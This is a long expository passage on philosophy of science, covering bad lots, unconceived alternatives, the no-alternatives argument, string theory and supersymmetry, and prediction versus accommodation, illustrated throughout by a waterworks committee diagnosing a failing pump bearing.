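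Other bad lots are *hard*, meaning that even experts who have searched diligently are not entitled to believe the best hypothesis in them. In the 1820s, Augustin Fresnel's theory that light is a transverse wave was the best explanation available for many optical effects, yet many physicists withheld belief. David Brewster, for example, objected that it could not account for how particular substances affect light. Davey therefore adds a second condition. A person may infer a hypothesis only if they are justified in believing both that it is the best of the easily available explanations and that it would remain the best if scientific inquiry freely continued. The condition includes "freely" because otherwise a dictator could make a theory more credible by closing the laboratories.

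A single test can sometimes eliminate a whole class of hypotheses, including ones nobody has thought of. Davey borrows an argument from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who points out that a detective can rule out every suspect over six feet tall without examining each one. The physicist Jean Perrin used a similar strategy to show that Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles suspended in a liquid, has no cause outside the liquid. Any outside influence would have made the particles move in a coordinated pattern, and he found only uncoordinated motion. The waterworks could likewise drive the pump with a diesel engine instead of the electric motor for a few months. If the bearing kept failing in the same way, the committee could dismiss every explanation that involves the motor's current, including those missing from its sheet.

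Davey admits that his rule may be redundant, because evidence strong enough to satisfy it might support the hypothesis directly. He also agrees with van Fraassen more than his title suggests, since both hold that ranking the available candidates doesn't justify belief in the winner. A committee that knows only what is on the sheet can't meet either of Davey's conditions.

### Unconceived alternatives

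Van Fraassen's argument needed only the possibility of a bad lot, but P. Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that science has regularly produced bad lots. He criticizes *eliminative inference*, in which scientists refute all but one of the explanations they have considered and accept the one that remains. According to Ruhmkorff's *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2011), Stanford holds that at any given time there are probably theories nobody has thought of that scientists would have to take seriously and that the existing evidence supports at least as well as it supports the accepted theory.

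Stanford's main cases come from nineteenth-century work on heredity. In 1868, Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body throws off tiny particles, which he called gemmules. He thought they collected in the reproductive organs and passed to the offspring, where they developed into parts like those they came from. This hypothesis, *pangenesis*, explained why children resemble their parents. It also explained how a feature can skip a generation, since some gemmules could lie dormant. Darwin believed that acquired features could be inherited, and pangenesis explained this too, because a muscle altered by exercise would throw off altered gemmules.

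On Darwin's account of heredity, the parent's nose helps to cause the child's nose. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered a common cause, in which the same hereditary material shapes both noses and the parent's nose contributes nothing. Both accounts predict family resemblance, so the likelihood ratio between them was close to 1 on much of Darwin's evidence. Darwin could not have calculated that ratio, because the alternative had not occurred to him.

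Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, looked for gemmules by transfusing blood between rabbits of different colours and found no effect on their offspring. But Stanford argues that Galton, too, failed to consider some alternatives. He assumed that units of hereditary material are expressed automatically, when their expression might depend on their relations to other units. He also assumed the material itself develops into the organs, when it might only encode them. August Weismann believed that hereditary material is divided up as an embryo's cells specialise, and did not conceive of a process that would leave a full copy in each specialised cell.

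From cases like these, Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too, so we should not believe our best fundamental theories, however useful they are. This resembles an older argument, the *pessimistic induction*, which infers that present theories are probably false because successful past theories were false. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, points out that critics of the older argument can answer that present theories are better than past ones. Stanford generalises about scientists rather than theories, so his critics have to argue that present scientists are better than past ones at thinking of every serious possibility.

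Ruhmkorff's later paper, *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, reasons that if there is very likely an unconceived theory as plausible as the best available one, the catch-all should be at least roughly as probable as the best available theory. Even if all the other available theories are refuted, the best one then has a probability of at most about one half. How strictly this limit applies depends on how likely the unconceived rival is to exist. Suppose, to simplify, that there is at most one equally plausible rival and that all other theories have been ruled out. The best available theory then has a probability of 50% if the rival certainly exists, but 90% if there is only a 20% chance that it does.

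### Individual scientists and the scientific community

Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith both objected in 2008 that Stanford's evidence concerns individual scientists. A large community may think of possibilities that none of its members would have found alone. Godfrey-Smith suggested that eliminative inference may depend unusually heavily on the community's size and its members' incentives. Ruhmkorff notes that Stanford's cases come from about 25 years of early research on heredity, and that other scientists supplied the missing alternatives fairly quickly by historical standards.

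Stanford had already replied in his book that the space of serious theories may have no clear boundary, in which case no amount of time would be enough to search it. Ruhmkorff grants that individual scientists are bad at noticing alternatives but denies that this shows many alternatives exist.

Ruhmkorff's main criticism is that Stanford's sample is biased, because Stanford chose episodes in which scientists accepted a theory that later scientists replaced. If scientists are better at comparing theories than at inventing them, then the theory that replaces an accepted one will usually be one that nobody had thought of when the older theory was accepted. Stanford's cases would therefore look much the same whether a field had countless plausible theories or only four. Several of the replaced theories were also successive attempts to explain the same thing, so at most one of them could have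 survived. Stanford could not have balanced the sample with current theories, because nobody can yet say whether those have rivals that nobody has thought of.

This criticism succeeds against the general conclusion. The cases are about as likely in a world with many alternatives as in a world with few, so they barely favor either. If there are few, past failures are even encouraging, because each one eliminated a possible mistake. However, Ruhmkorff admits that scientists who accept the last surviving theory still need evidence that no serious rival remains. A long, determined search that finds no alternatives might provide this evidence, though he thinks it could take generations to accumulate.

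Magnus objects instead that the plausibility of an alternative depends on what people know at the time. All the motions that physicists had observed by 1785 were too slow to show a difference between Newton's mechanics and special relativity, but that didn't make the two theories equally well supported. By the standards of 1785, physicists could have dismissed relativity as a fantasy, much as people now dismiss the idea that they live in a computer simulation. Stanford counts an alternative as serious if scientists later accept it, which lets later evidence increase the plausibility that a theory had earlier.

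Magnus concludes that Stanford's argument works only case by case. If a murder took place in a secluded manor and one of five people must have done it, clearing four of them shows that the fifth did it. When scientists eliminate rival theories about remote or unfamiliar parts of nature, they often have no guarantee that the true theory is among those they considered. Some theories don't depend on elimination. Astronomers have observed the sun's gravity bending starlight during eclipses, and because the sun is a typical star, they can infer that other stars bend light too.

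Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, accepts that scientists routinely miss alternatives but calls Stanford's argument "a novel red herring". He thinks the important question is whether the parts of a theory that deserve belief will survive when something better replaces it. For example, physicists have held very different theories of the electron, but they have all believed in negative charge and could manipulate it systematically. Magnus replies that Stanford's argument is still worth having because it explains *why* past theories turned out to be false.

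Chakravartty's point is useful to anyone who has to act. The committee doesn't need a complete and correct account of how current gets into the bearing. If the source listed on the sheet is a faulty motor winding and the real source is the motor's speed controller, an insulated bearing may still work. But this kind of partial correctness doesn't help if the real cause isn't electrical.

The right answer may also fail to reach a reviewer even after someone has thought of it. Frost-Arnold's *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* lists theories that scientists considered, rejected and later accepted. Ptolemy discussed the idea that the Earth rotates and argued against it. Most leading researchers of the eighteenth century knew the theory that heat is the motion of small particles but preferred to think of heat as a substance. Daniel Bernoulli published something very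 close to the modern theory of gases in 1738, about a century before it was widely accepted. In these cases, scientists had generated the right theory but their selection rule excluded it, so generating more ideas would not have helped.

### How institutions narrow the choice of research

Research directions are not true or false, but a set of them can still leave out a direction much better than any it contains. A grant panel that only compares the proposals it receives will not notice that a better one is missing.

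Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, answers Godfrey-Smith by arguing that modern scientific communities are *more* likely to miss alternatives than earlier ones, despite being larger and better funded. He blames three historical changes, one of which is professionalisation. Until the mid-nineteenth century, most scientists were what the historian Martin Rudwick called "gentlemanly specialists", who lived on private wealth, patronage or income from other work. Their patrons seldom knew enough to dictate methods or theories. Once science became a salaried job, a researcher's income depended on whether colleagues thought the work interesting and promising, so it became risky to pursue an idea that most of them considered misguided.

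The next change was the growth of state funding after the Second World War. In 1945, Vannevar Bush persuaded the American government that progress comes from "the free play of free intellects", and this eventually led to the National Science Foundation. But the system that developed funds particular projects after other scientists have reviewed them. Stanford quotes the physicist Luis Alvarez, who said that no group of his peers would have approved his 72-inch bubble chamber, an instrument for recording the tracks of particles. Officials also have reasons to be cautious, because a risky project that fails can get them into trouble. Stanford's third change is the growth of "Big Science", research on a very large scale.

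These pressures affect scientists before any panel meets. Applicants who expect reviewers to be conservative will write conservative proposals or keep their stranger ideas to themselves. The panel may then conclude that the field has no unusual ideas worth funding, when it has only seen what applicants thought it would approve. Even an open-minded panel could face this problem if applicants expected it to be conservative.

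Stanford cites two experiments on reviewers. Mahoney (1977) found that referees rated a manuscript's methods, presentation and overall contribution more highly when it agreed with their presumed theoretical views. Resch and colleagues (2000) invented studies of medical treatments and found that reviewers preferred studies supporting conventional treatments to studies supporting unorthodox ones, even when the evidence was equally strong. Part of this preference could be reasonable, because the same evidence should leave a reviewer less convinced of an improbable claim than of a probable one. This justification is weaker for ratings of methods, though a very surprising result can itself be a sign that something went wrong in the experiment.

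Neither experiment counts the ideas that scientists never proposed, so Stanford's historical comparison remains uncertain. Wealthy amateurs could ignore their colleagues' opinions, but there were few of them, and most people with ideas about nature had neither the money nor the social position to join them. Stanford's argument works only if the loss of independence outweighs an enormous increase in the number of researchers, and he doesn't measure either. He does point out that better communication has drawbacks. In mathematical models by Kevin Zollman, communities whose members share more information agree faster but are also more likely to settle on a mistaken view too early.

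Whether a panel should worry about any of this may depend on how confident it is in current theories. A panel that gives the accepted theory a 90% chance may still sensibly spend a small part of its budget on alternatives, if finding a better theory would be valuable enough. Dellsén reports in *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?* that Stanford has argued that people who think the main parts of our best theories are approximately true have little or no reason to encourage radically different ones. That conclusion doesn't follow if they are confident rather than certain.

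### Estimating what a list has left out

A reviewer who accepts that a list may be incomplete still has to estimate how much is missing. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how well people do this. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can fail into branches. Theirs covered the reasons a car might not start. The full version had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine faults and vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

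People who saw the full tree put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". For other groups, the experimenters removed three of the six named branches. Failures of those kinds now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen by the share the first group had assigned to the missing branches.

| Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share implied by the full-tree group |
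|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 14% | 47% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine faults | 23% | 61% |

People who saw the shorter trees gave most of the removed branches' probability to the branches that remained. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing, so ignorance of cars was not the only cause. Asking participants to think about what the tree had left out helped only partly. Splitting one branch into two increased the total probability people gave it, so a list's author can make a cause seem more likely just by describing it in more detail.

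In 1988, Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo reported the same neglect among managers in the hospitality trade. Researchers disagreed about the explanation, and Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued that year that people may stretch the remaining categories to cover what is missing. For example, someone who sees no branch for the ignition might count a bad electrical connection as a battery problem. If so, part of the shift comes from relabelling failures rather than forgetting them. In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler included the fault-tree results in a general theory that people judge an event more probable when its description spells out the different ways it could happen.

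The implied shares in the table also come from the estimates of people who saw the full tree, not from breakdown statistics, and those people may have assigned too large a share to the causes it listed. Participants may also have assumed that anyone drawing up a diagram of car faults would include the main ones. That assumption is sensible for an engineer's list, but it would be a serious mistake for a list that the pump's manufacturer had trimmed. The committee set aside 20% for causes missing from its sheet, about what participants in the experiment allowed when half of the named branches were gone.

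## What a failed search for alternatives shows

Instead of guessing what its sheet has left out, the committee could pay someone to look for a sixth cause. Suppose she spends a month looking and finds nothing. Philosophers disagree over whether this kind of observation, which is about the search rather than the pump, can support a hypothesis at all. The disagreement matters most in fundamental physics, where no experiment can test some theories and physicists defend them partly by pointing out that nobody has found an alternative that works.

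### The no-alternatives argument

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, set out to prove that such a failure does support the theory. They use four variables:

- T: the theory is *empirically adequate*, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- Y: the number of alternatives to the theory.
- D: the difficulty of the problem, which also covers how clever the scientists are and what mathematics, computers and experiments they have.
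- F: scientists have looked hard for an alternative, for a long time, and have not found one.

An alternative must satisfy the same theoretical constraints as the theory, fit the existing data, and make different predictions about some future experiments. Theories with identical predictions count as one, as do versions that differ only in a parameter's value, because otherwise anyone could easily produce a large number of alternatives.

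The theory doesn't predict F, since a theory of gravity implies nothing about whether physicists will find another one. The two are connected through Y, the number of alternatives. Dardashti and Hartmann, in *Assessing Scientific Theories*, compare this to the connection between yellow fingers and heart disease. Smoking causes both, so a doctor who notices yellow fingers has some evidence of heart disease, even though yellow fingers don't damage the heart. Likewise, a shortage of alternatives would make scientists more likely to find none, and the theory they do have more likely to be right.

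The proof needs five assumptions:

1. Y screens off F from T. For someone who knows how many alternatives exist, the failure to find one changes nothing.
2. D is independent of Y.
3. At a given difficulty, extra alternatives never make failure more likely. With a given number of alternatives, extra difficulty never makes failure less likely.
4. Extra alternatives never make the theory more likely to be adequate.
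5. For at least one pair of numbers that Y might take, the smaller makes both failure and adequacy strictly more likely.

If all five hold, P(T | F) is greater than P(T), so the failed search raises the theory's probability. Dawid and colleagues show that this is also true for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives but isn't certain of it.

The idea of the proof is that F and T tend to occur together because a small Y favours both. The difference P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) measures how far they go together. It works out as a sum with one term for each level of difficulty and each pair of values, i and k, that Y might take. Apart from a multiplier that can't be negative, each term is

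[P(T | Y = i) − P(T | Y = k)] × [P(F | Y = i, D) − P(F | Y = k, D)]

Assumptions 3 and 4 prevent the two brackets from having opposite signs, so no term is negative. Assumption 5 makes at least one term positive, so the sum is positive.

### How much a failed search is worth

The theorem guarantees that the probability goes up, but not by how much. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that no rival exists. The theory has a probability of 0.9 if there is no rival and 0.3 if there is at least one, which makes 0.48 overall. (The first figure is 0.9 rather than 1 because the constraints that exclude every rival could themselves be wrong.)

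Suppose a search that would find an existing rival 80% of the time fails. Failure was certain if no rival exists and had a probability of 0.2 otherwise, so its overall probability was 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.44. The probability that no rival exists rises to 0.3 / 0.44, about 0.68, and the theory's probability rises to 0.71. If the search would have found an existing rival only 10% of the time, the probability of failure was 0.93, and the theory's probability rises only to 0.49.

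The proof gives the same answer. With two cases there is only one term, 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.2), or about 0.10. Dividing by the probability of failure, 0.44, gives a rise of 0.23. The last factor, 1 − 0.2, is the chance that the search finds a rival if one exists. If the search couldn't have succeeded, this factor is zero and there is no rise.

A reviewer seldom knows whether a search was the 80% kind or the 10% kind. The committee could roughly check this by striking a known cause off the sheet, giving the rest to an engineer who hasn't seen the original, and seeing whether she names the missing cause. This probably overstates her ability, since a cause somebody has already thought of should be easier to find than one nobody has.

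Several people can search, and then it matters whether they miss the same things.

| Who searched | Chance that all of them miss an existing rival | Probability of the theory after they fail |
|---|---|---|
| One person with a 10% chance of success | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| One person with a 50% chance | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Ten people with a 50% chance each, sharing every blind spot | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| One person with an 80% chance | 0.20 | 0.71 |
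| Three independent people with a 50% chance each | 0.125 | 0.76 |
| Ten independent people with a 50% chance each | 0.001 | 0.90 |

In this example, failed searches by ten independent searchers raise the theory's probability almost as high as any search could. If all ten searchers would miss the same alternatives, nine of the ten reports add nothing.

Most groups fall somewhere in between. Suppose one rival in five is of a kind that nobody trained in the field would consider. A thousand searchers from that field will still miss it, so their failure can't raise the theory's probability above 0.71. Three people of only moderate ability do better if their blind spots are independent. Godfrey-Smith's point that a community may think of what its members would miss therefore depends on how different those members are. Ten graduates of the same engineering course, or ten runs of the same AI model,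 may be little better than one searcher.

### Scarce alternatives or poor searchers

A reviewer who hears that nobody has found a rival may conclude that the searchers weren't good enough to find one. Dawid and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves, since F is evidence for a high D as well as for a low Y. Suppose the committee thinks the search was equally likely to be of the 80% or the 10% kind. Its failure then raises the theory's probability from 0.48 to 0.56, but it raises the probability that the search was of the 10% kind from 0.50 to 0.68, so the committee learns more about the searcher than about the theory.

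Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, accepts that the argument is weak on its own for this reason, so he also looks at the field's record. Suppose physicists found no alternatives to earlier theories, and those theories went on to pass their tests. Poor searching can't explain that, because physicists who kept overlooking rivals would often have backed the wrong theory. A good record is therefore evidence that alternatives are scarce in the field, and that the latest search failed for the same reason.

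The best example is the Higgs mechanism, which physicists use to explain how elementary particles can have mass. From the mid-1980s they were fairly sure the Higgs particle existed, because they could find no other model that worked. Experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, discovered it in 2012. In a post on Oxford University Press's blog, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger count this as a striking success for the argument. The physicists had been confident only about the general mechanism, and they knew of several specific versions. The committee could be in the same position if it found no alternative to an electrical cause but couldn't say where the current came from.

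A track record has to include failures such as Darwin's pangenesis, though. Dawid would reply that nineteenth-century heredity differs from modern particle physics. That is fair, but the comparison then depends on which past theories resemble the new one. He suggests counting those for which scientists had also searched for alternatives and found none. This is sensible, but he gives examples, not a success rate, and people are more likely to remember a success like the Higgs than a theory that had no rivals and turned out false.

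The result also depends on how likely the reviewer thought it was, before the search, that no rival existed. If that chance is 0.01 instead of 0.3, a failed search that had an 80% chance of finding any existing rival raises the theory's probability only from 0.31 to 0.33. Menon (2018) attacks the argument on this point in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*. According to Dawid, Menon charges that the argument can be significant only if someone has "gerrymandered" the prior probabilities for the number of alternatives. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that a field's success makes the necessary priors plausible, so he is again relying on the field's record. A strong enough search would not need that record. Even from a starting chance of 0.01, the failure of ten independent searchers, each with a 50% chance of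 finding any existing rival, would raise the theory's probability from 0.31 to 0.85, though few fields could show that their searchers were that independent.

### Doubts about the assumptions

Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, raises a more basic objection, that the proof begs the question. He asks why anyone should accept Assumption 4, which ties the theory's probability to the number of its alternatives. Dawid and colleagues argue that scientists have no perfectly reliable way to pick the true theory out of all those that fit the data, so they are more likely to have found it if there are few such theories. Van Basshuysen replies that this is a fact about scientists, and that anyone who lets it affect the theory's probability is arguing from authority and has already accepted the kind of evidence the proof was meant to justify. The assumption would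 also follow if the theory and its rivals were equally probable, but he sees no grounds for treating a theory that scientists hold for good reasons the same way as rivals that nobody has described.

He is right that the theorem won't persuade someone who refuses to count facts about scientists as evidence. But facts about people can be evidence, as the engineer's proposal was. Assumption 4 doesn't depend on authority or a lottery, because theories that make conflicting predictions can't all be adequate, so any probability a reviewer gives to the rivals can't also go to the theory. Van Basshuysen asks why a million alternatives should be worse than a hundred. Perhaps they aren't, but the theorem requires a difference between only two of the possible numbers of alternatives, such as zero and one.

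He also offers a counterexample in which ten hypotheses are equally probable and five of them imply some background hypothesis. Ruling out one of the five lowers the background hypothesis from 50% to 44%. Van Basshuysen argues that this drop should count against the remaining four, and he calculates that each falls from 10% to about 9.9%, even though it has one fewer rival. This counts the same evidence twice. The background hypothesis became less probable only because one of the hypotheses that imply it was ruled out, which is no reason to doubt the other four. Under Bayes' theorem, each of the nine remaining hypotheses rises to 11%.

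Assumption 4 can also fail because a constraint on the hypotheses is mistaken. Suppose the waterworks insists that every explanation must fit its breakdown log, and the log has the wrong dates. Few explanations will fit, and those that do will probably be false. The shortage of alternatives then results from the mistaken constraint, and it counts against the hypothesis that survives.

Assumption 2 is doubtful too, because the number of alternatives may be connected with how hard they are to find. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proves a more general theorem that doesn't require the two to be independent, and explores the limits of the argument. The theorem still needs some other restriction to rule out cases like the following. A theory has either one undiscovered rival, which scientists would find 80% of the time, or ten that depend on such unfamiliar mathematics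 that scientists would find at least one only 5% of the time. The two cases are equally likely at first, and the theory's probability is 50% in the first and 10% in the second. If scientists find nothing, ten rivals become almost five times as probable as one, and the theory's probability falls from 30% to 17%.

### String theory

String theory treats elementary particles as tiny vibrating strings and aims to describe gravity together with the other forces. Many physicists who work on it have trusted it for decades, but Dardashti and Hartmann note that it has made no testable predictions of its own and that no laboratory can reach the energies needed for a test.

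Dawid thinks the case for string theory needs three arguments together. The first is that physicists have failed to find alternatives, and the second is that particle physics has succeeded in the past. But string theory is so much harder and less well understood than its predecessors that the field's record may not carry over. He therefore adds a third argument, that physicists developed the theory to solve one problem and then found that it explained several others. If a field has many problems and only a few possible theories, each theory must solve several problems on average, so unexpected explanations suggest that alternatives are scarce. He admits that they could also arise because the problems are connected, whichever theory is right. He doesn't claim the three arguments settle the matter, and says no argument of this kind has ever been conclusive in any science.

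The physicist Carlo Rovelli objects that only empirical evidence can confirm a theory in the ordinary sense. Dardashti and Hartmann reply that he is confusing confirmation with acceptance. In the Bayesian sense, evidence that raises a theory's probability from 1% to 5% confirms it, though 5% is too low to accept it. This answers Rovelli's point about the word, but it makes the claim of confirmation much weaker, since a critic could agree that string theory's probability has risen to 5% and still think physicists trust it far too much.

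The quality of the search is the more serious problem. Dardashti and Hartmann say that a failure to find alternatives is informative only if physicists have tried to explore the possible ones, and that physicists don't commonly set out to produce many rival theories. Dawid himself lists reasons for working on a theory that are unrelated to whether it is right. A young physicist may choose the most popular theory because it offers the best job prospects, and a field may prefer to work out the theory it has before starting a tedious search for others. These are sensible reasons, but they mean that the number of physicists developing string theory doesn't show how many have looked for a rival and failed. Physicists also disagree about whether the search has failed. Rovelli works on loop quantum gravity, another approach to quantum gravity, and whether it counts as an alternative depends on whether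 the constraints require a theory to cover the other forces as well.

### Supersymmetry

Supersymmetry is easier to test by experiment. It is the hypothesis that every known kind of particle has a partner, which would have to be heavier because experiments would otherwise have detected it. Many physicists expected CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to produce some of these partners, but it has found none so far. In *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, Dawid and Wells (2024) calculate how strongly several imaginary physicists should believe in a version with relatively light partners.

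Much of the support for supersymmetry comes from calculations of how the strengths of three of the basic forces change with energy. At very high energies, the three strengths become nearly equal. Physicists would expect this if supersymmetry and a grand unified theory, in which the three forces are aspects of a single one, were both true. If neither is true, the probability of this near-equality in the model is one in a thousand.

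That looks like a likelihood ratio of 1,000, but there could be another explanation that nobody has thought of. If a physicist gives that possibility a probability of 2.5%, and the unknown explanation would make the meeting certain, then the probability of the meeting without either idea is at least 2.5%, and the ratio drops to about 40. At 1.25% it is about 75, and at 5% about 20. A more striking coincidence would hardly raise the ratio. Even if the odds against it were a trillion to one, the ratio at 2.5% would still be about 40. Dawid and Wells draw the same conclusion about a different argument for supersymmetry, which starts from the enormous gap between two of the basic energy scales in physics. They say the strength of that argument depends on the threat of unconceived alternatives, and barely on the size of the gap.

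| Imaginary physicist | Prior for light supersymmetry | Chance given to each unconceived explanation | Belief before the LHC | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 10% | 1.25% | 82% | 61% |
| Neutral | 10% | 2.5% | 69% | 54% |
| Pessimist | 5% | 5% | 22% | 19% |

The optimist and the neutral physicist have the same priors for supersymmetry and for grand unification. Before the LHC, they disagree about unconceived explanations and about how far to trust the argument from the gap between energy scales. After the LHC, that argument no longer favours supersymmetry, so the remaining difference of seven percentage points comes entirely from their disagreement about unconceived explanations. The pessimist has lower priors for both theories, so her doubts about unconceived explanations account for only part of her low figure.

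The LHC's results lower these beliefs less than one might expect. Dawid and Wells assign half of supersymmetry's prior probability to versions in which the LHC would probably find no superpartners, so finding none counts against supersymmetry by a likelihood ratio of only 2 to 1. The LHC also found that the Higgs particle is fairly light. In their model, this result has a probability of 90% under supersymmetry and 30% under the standard theory alone.

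Dawid and Wells chose all these inputs and say they aren't advocating particular values. They keep their figures for unconceived explanations low partly because nobody has proposed another explanation of the coincidence and it is hard to imagine one, so these figures themselves depend on a failed search. They take 2.5% as the default because they suppose that about one in forty theories that initially look as promising as supersymmetry did will turn out to work. Someone persuaded by Stanford's history or the fault-tree experiment might prefer 20%, which would limit the likelihood ratio for the meeting of the three forces to at most 5.

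## Hypotheses fitted to the data and hypotheses that predicted them

Part of the case for string theory is that it explained facts it wasn't built to explain. The analyst at the waterworks instead adjusted each explanation on his sheet until it accounted for all eleven breakdowns in the log. Many people would trust his explanations less than ones that had predicted the breakdowns, and philosophers have disagreed for centuries about whether they should. In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, Maher (1988) lists Leibniz, Whewell, Peirce and Popper among those who gave prediction extra weight, and Mill and Keynes among those who didn't.

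### Two meanings of "prediction"

In the *temporal* sense, a hypothesis predicts data if it was proposed before anyone knew them. In the *heuristic* sense, it predicts data if they weren't used to build it. A hypothesis accommodates data if it fits them without predicting them. A hypothesis can predict data in one sense but not the other. Astronomers knew long before Einstein that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. On the usual account, which some scholars dispute, Einstein didn't use this to construct general relativity. If so, his theory predicted the shift in the heuristic sense but not the temporal one.

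Most philosophers now prefer the heuristic sense, because it is hard to see why the date of a measurement should matter in itself. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, point out that this sense is much harder to apply, because anyone can check dates but it is difficult to find out what a scientist had in mind. Someone who knew a result may also have tailored a theory to it without noticing.

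Data can support a hypothesis that was built to accommodate them, though a few philosophers have held that they cannot, since the author made sure they would fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives an example from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, in which a teacher adds up a class's test scores, divides by the number of students and announces the average. The teacher built this hypothesis entirely from the data, and it is as certain as a hypothesis can be. The procedure would have produced a hypothesis that fit any set of scores, but that hypothesis would not have fit if it were false. Philosophers still disagree about whether prediction gives more support than accommodation, and why it would.

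### Maher's coin

Maher imagines two people and a normal-looking coin. One person records 99 tosses, then reads them back and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. The other writes down 100 results before the first toss, in no obvious pattern and ending with heads, and the first 99 tosses match his list. Both people have asserted the same hypothesis, and the same 99 tosses support it. But the people Maher asked gave heads about an even chance on the hundredth toss in the first case, and judged it nearly certain in the second.

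Bayes' theorem shows why. For simplicity, Maher supposes that each person either has a perfect method of foretelling tosses or is merely guessing. Say a reviewer gives the perfect method a prior probability of one in a thousand. Somebody with the method will announce any number of tosses correctly, while a guesser has a chance of 1/2 of getting one right, 1/4 of getting two right, and 1/2ⁿ of getting n right. After n correct announcements, the odds that the person has the method are therefore

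1/999 × 2ⁿ

Someone with the method and a guesser can both copy down results without error after seeing them, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds that the person has the method stay at 1 to 999. If p is the probability that the person has the method, the next announcement is right with probability p + (1 − p)/2, because someone with the method is always right and a guesser is right half the time.

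| Tosses right so far | Probability of a method, if announced in advance | Chance that the next is right, if announced in advance | Chance that the next is right, if copied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 52% | 50% |
| 10 | 51% | 75% | 50% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 99.95% | 50% |

A reviewer who gave the method only one chance in a trillion would need 40 correct tosses to reach even odds. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about one in 6 × 10²⁹, so 99 correct predictions would outweigh even that prior. These figures assume that the reviewer hears about everyone who tried, not only the one who succeeded. Maher later showed that the result doesn't depend on methods being either perfect or useless.

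Maher sets conditions on this advantage. If the reviewer already knows how reliable the method is, they learn nothing about it from a successful prediction, so prediction and accommodation count equally. The choice of who predicts and who looks first must also be uninformative. Suppose the experimenter tosses the coin a hundred times in private, shows people the first 99 results only if the hundredth was heads, and asks for a prediction otherwise. Anyone who then predicts heads for the hundredth toss is certain to be wrong, even if their first 99 predictions were right.

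Maher's historical example is Dmitri Mendeleyev, the Russian chemist who in 1871 left gaps in a table of 62 elements and described three unknown elements that should fill them. Chemists had little faith in looking for such patterns. When John Newlands presented one in 1866, someone asked whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order. But after chemists discovered gallium and scandium, which matched two of Mendeleyev's descriptions, they came to expect the third, and the Royal Society gave Mendeleyev a medal in 1882, four years before germanium was discovered. Maher argues that a table of 64 elements is hardly better evidence than one of 62, so the predictions themselves must have impressed the chemists. The table also made sense of many facts that chemists already knew, however, and Douglas and Magnus conclude that it remains unclear how far the predictions persuaded anyone.

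### Good aim and talent

Roger White (2003) compares a theorist to an archer whose target is the truth. If she chooses a theory that fits some data, either she designed it to fit, she was lucky, or she has good aim, meaning that the way she chooses theories gives her a good chance of hitting the truth. The fit is evidence of good aim only if she didn't design the theory to fit.

White's argument avoids a mistake in a more popular one, which claims that only a theory's truth could explain why it fits data nobody built it to fit. Whether a theory implies some data is a matter of logic, so the theory's history can't explain it. The theorist's choice of a theory that implies the data is what needs explaining.

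White's account is close to Maher's, but White thinks that prediction keeps some of its advantage even for a reviewer who has all of the scientific community's evidence. His reason is that nobody knows exactly how reliable scientists' instruments, senses and rules for weighing evidence are, and a successful prediction is evidence about that too. This seems right, though the advantage should be small in a field whose methods already have a long record.

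According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, Kahn, Landsburg and Stockman explained the advantage of prediction by arguing that predictive success confirms that a scientist is talented and so more likely to endorse a good theory. If scientists can choose whether to look at the data first, their choice may be evidence of talent as well. Suppose half of all engineers are talented, and 60% of the talented ones but only 20% of the others commit to a prediction before the mechanic opens the bearing. Committing early then raises the probability that an engineer is talented from 50% to 75%. If talented engineers' predictions come true 80% of the time and other engineers' 20%, a success raises it further, to 92%. A failure lowers it to 43%, which is still higher than the 33% for an engineer who waited to look.

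These invented figures depend on untalented engineers being afraid of failure. If a wrong prediction carries no penalty, they will commit themselves just as often as the talented ones. The committee will then learn nothing from that choice and can judge the engineers only by their results.

### Overfitting

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober trace the problem to how people fit hypotheses to data that contain errors. Suppose a bearing wears by exactly 10 thousandths of a millimetre a month, and the gauge is off by one thousandth each time, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. After four months, an analyst fits the readings with the best-fitting straight line, which has two adjustable coefficients, and with a cubic, which has four and can therefore pass through all four points exactly.

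| Month | True wear | Gauge reading | Straight line | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 10.6 | 11 |
| 2 | 20 | 19 | 20.2 | 19 |
| 3 | 30 | 31 | 29.8 | 31 |
| 4 | 40 | 39 | 39.4 | 39 |
| 5 | 50 | none yet | 49 | 35 |

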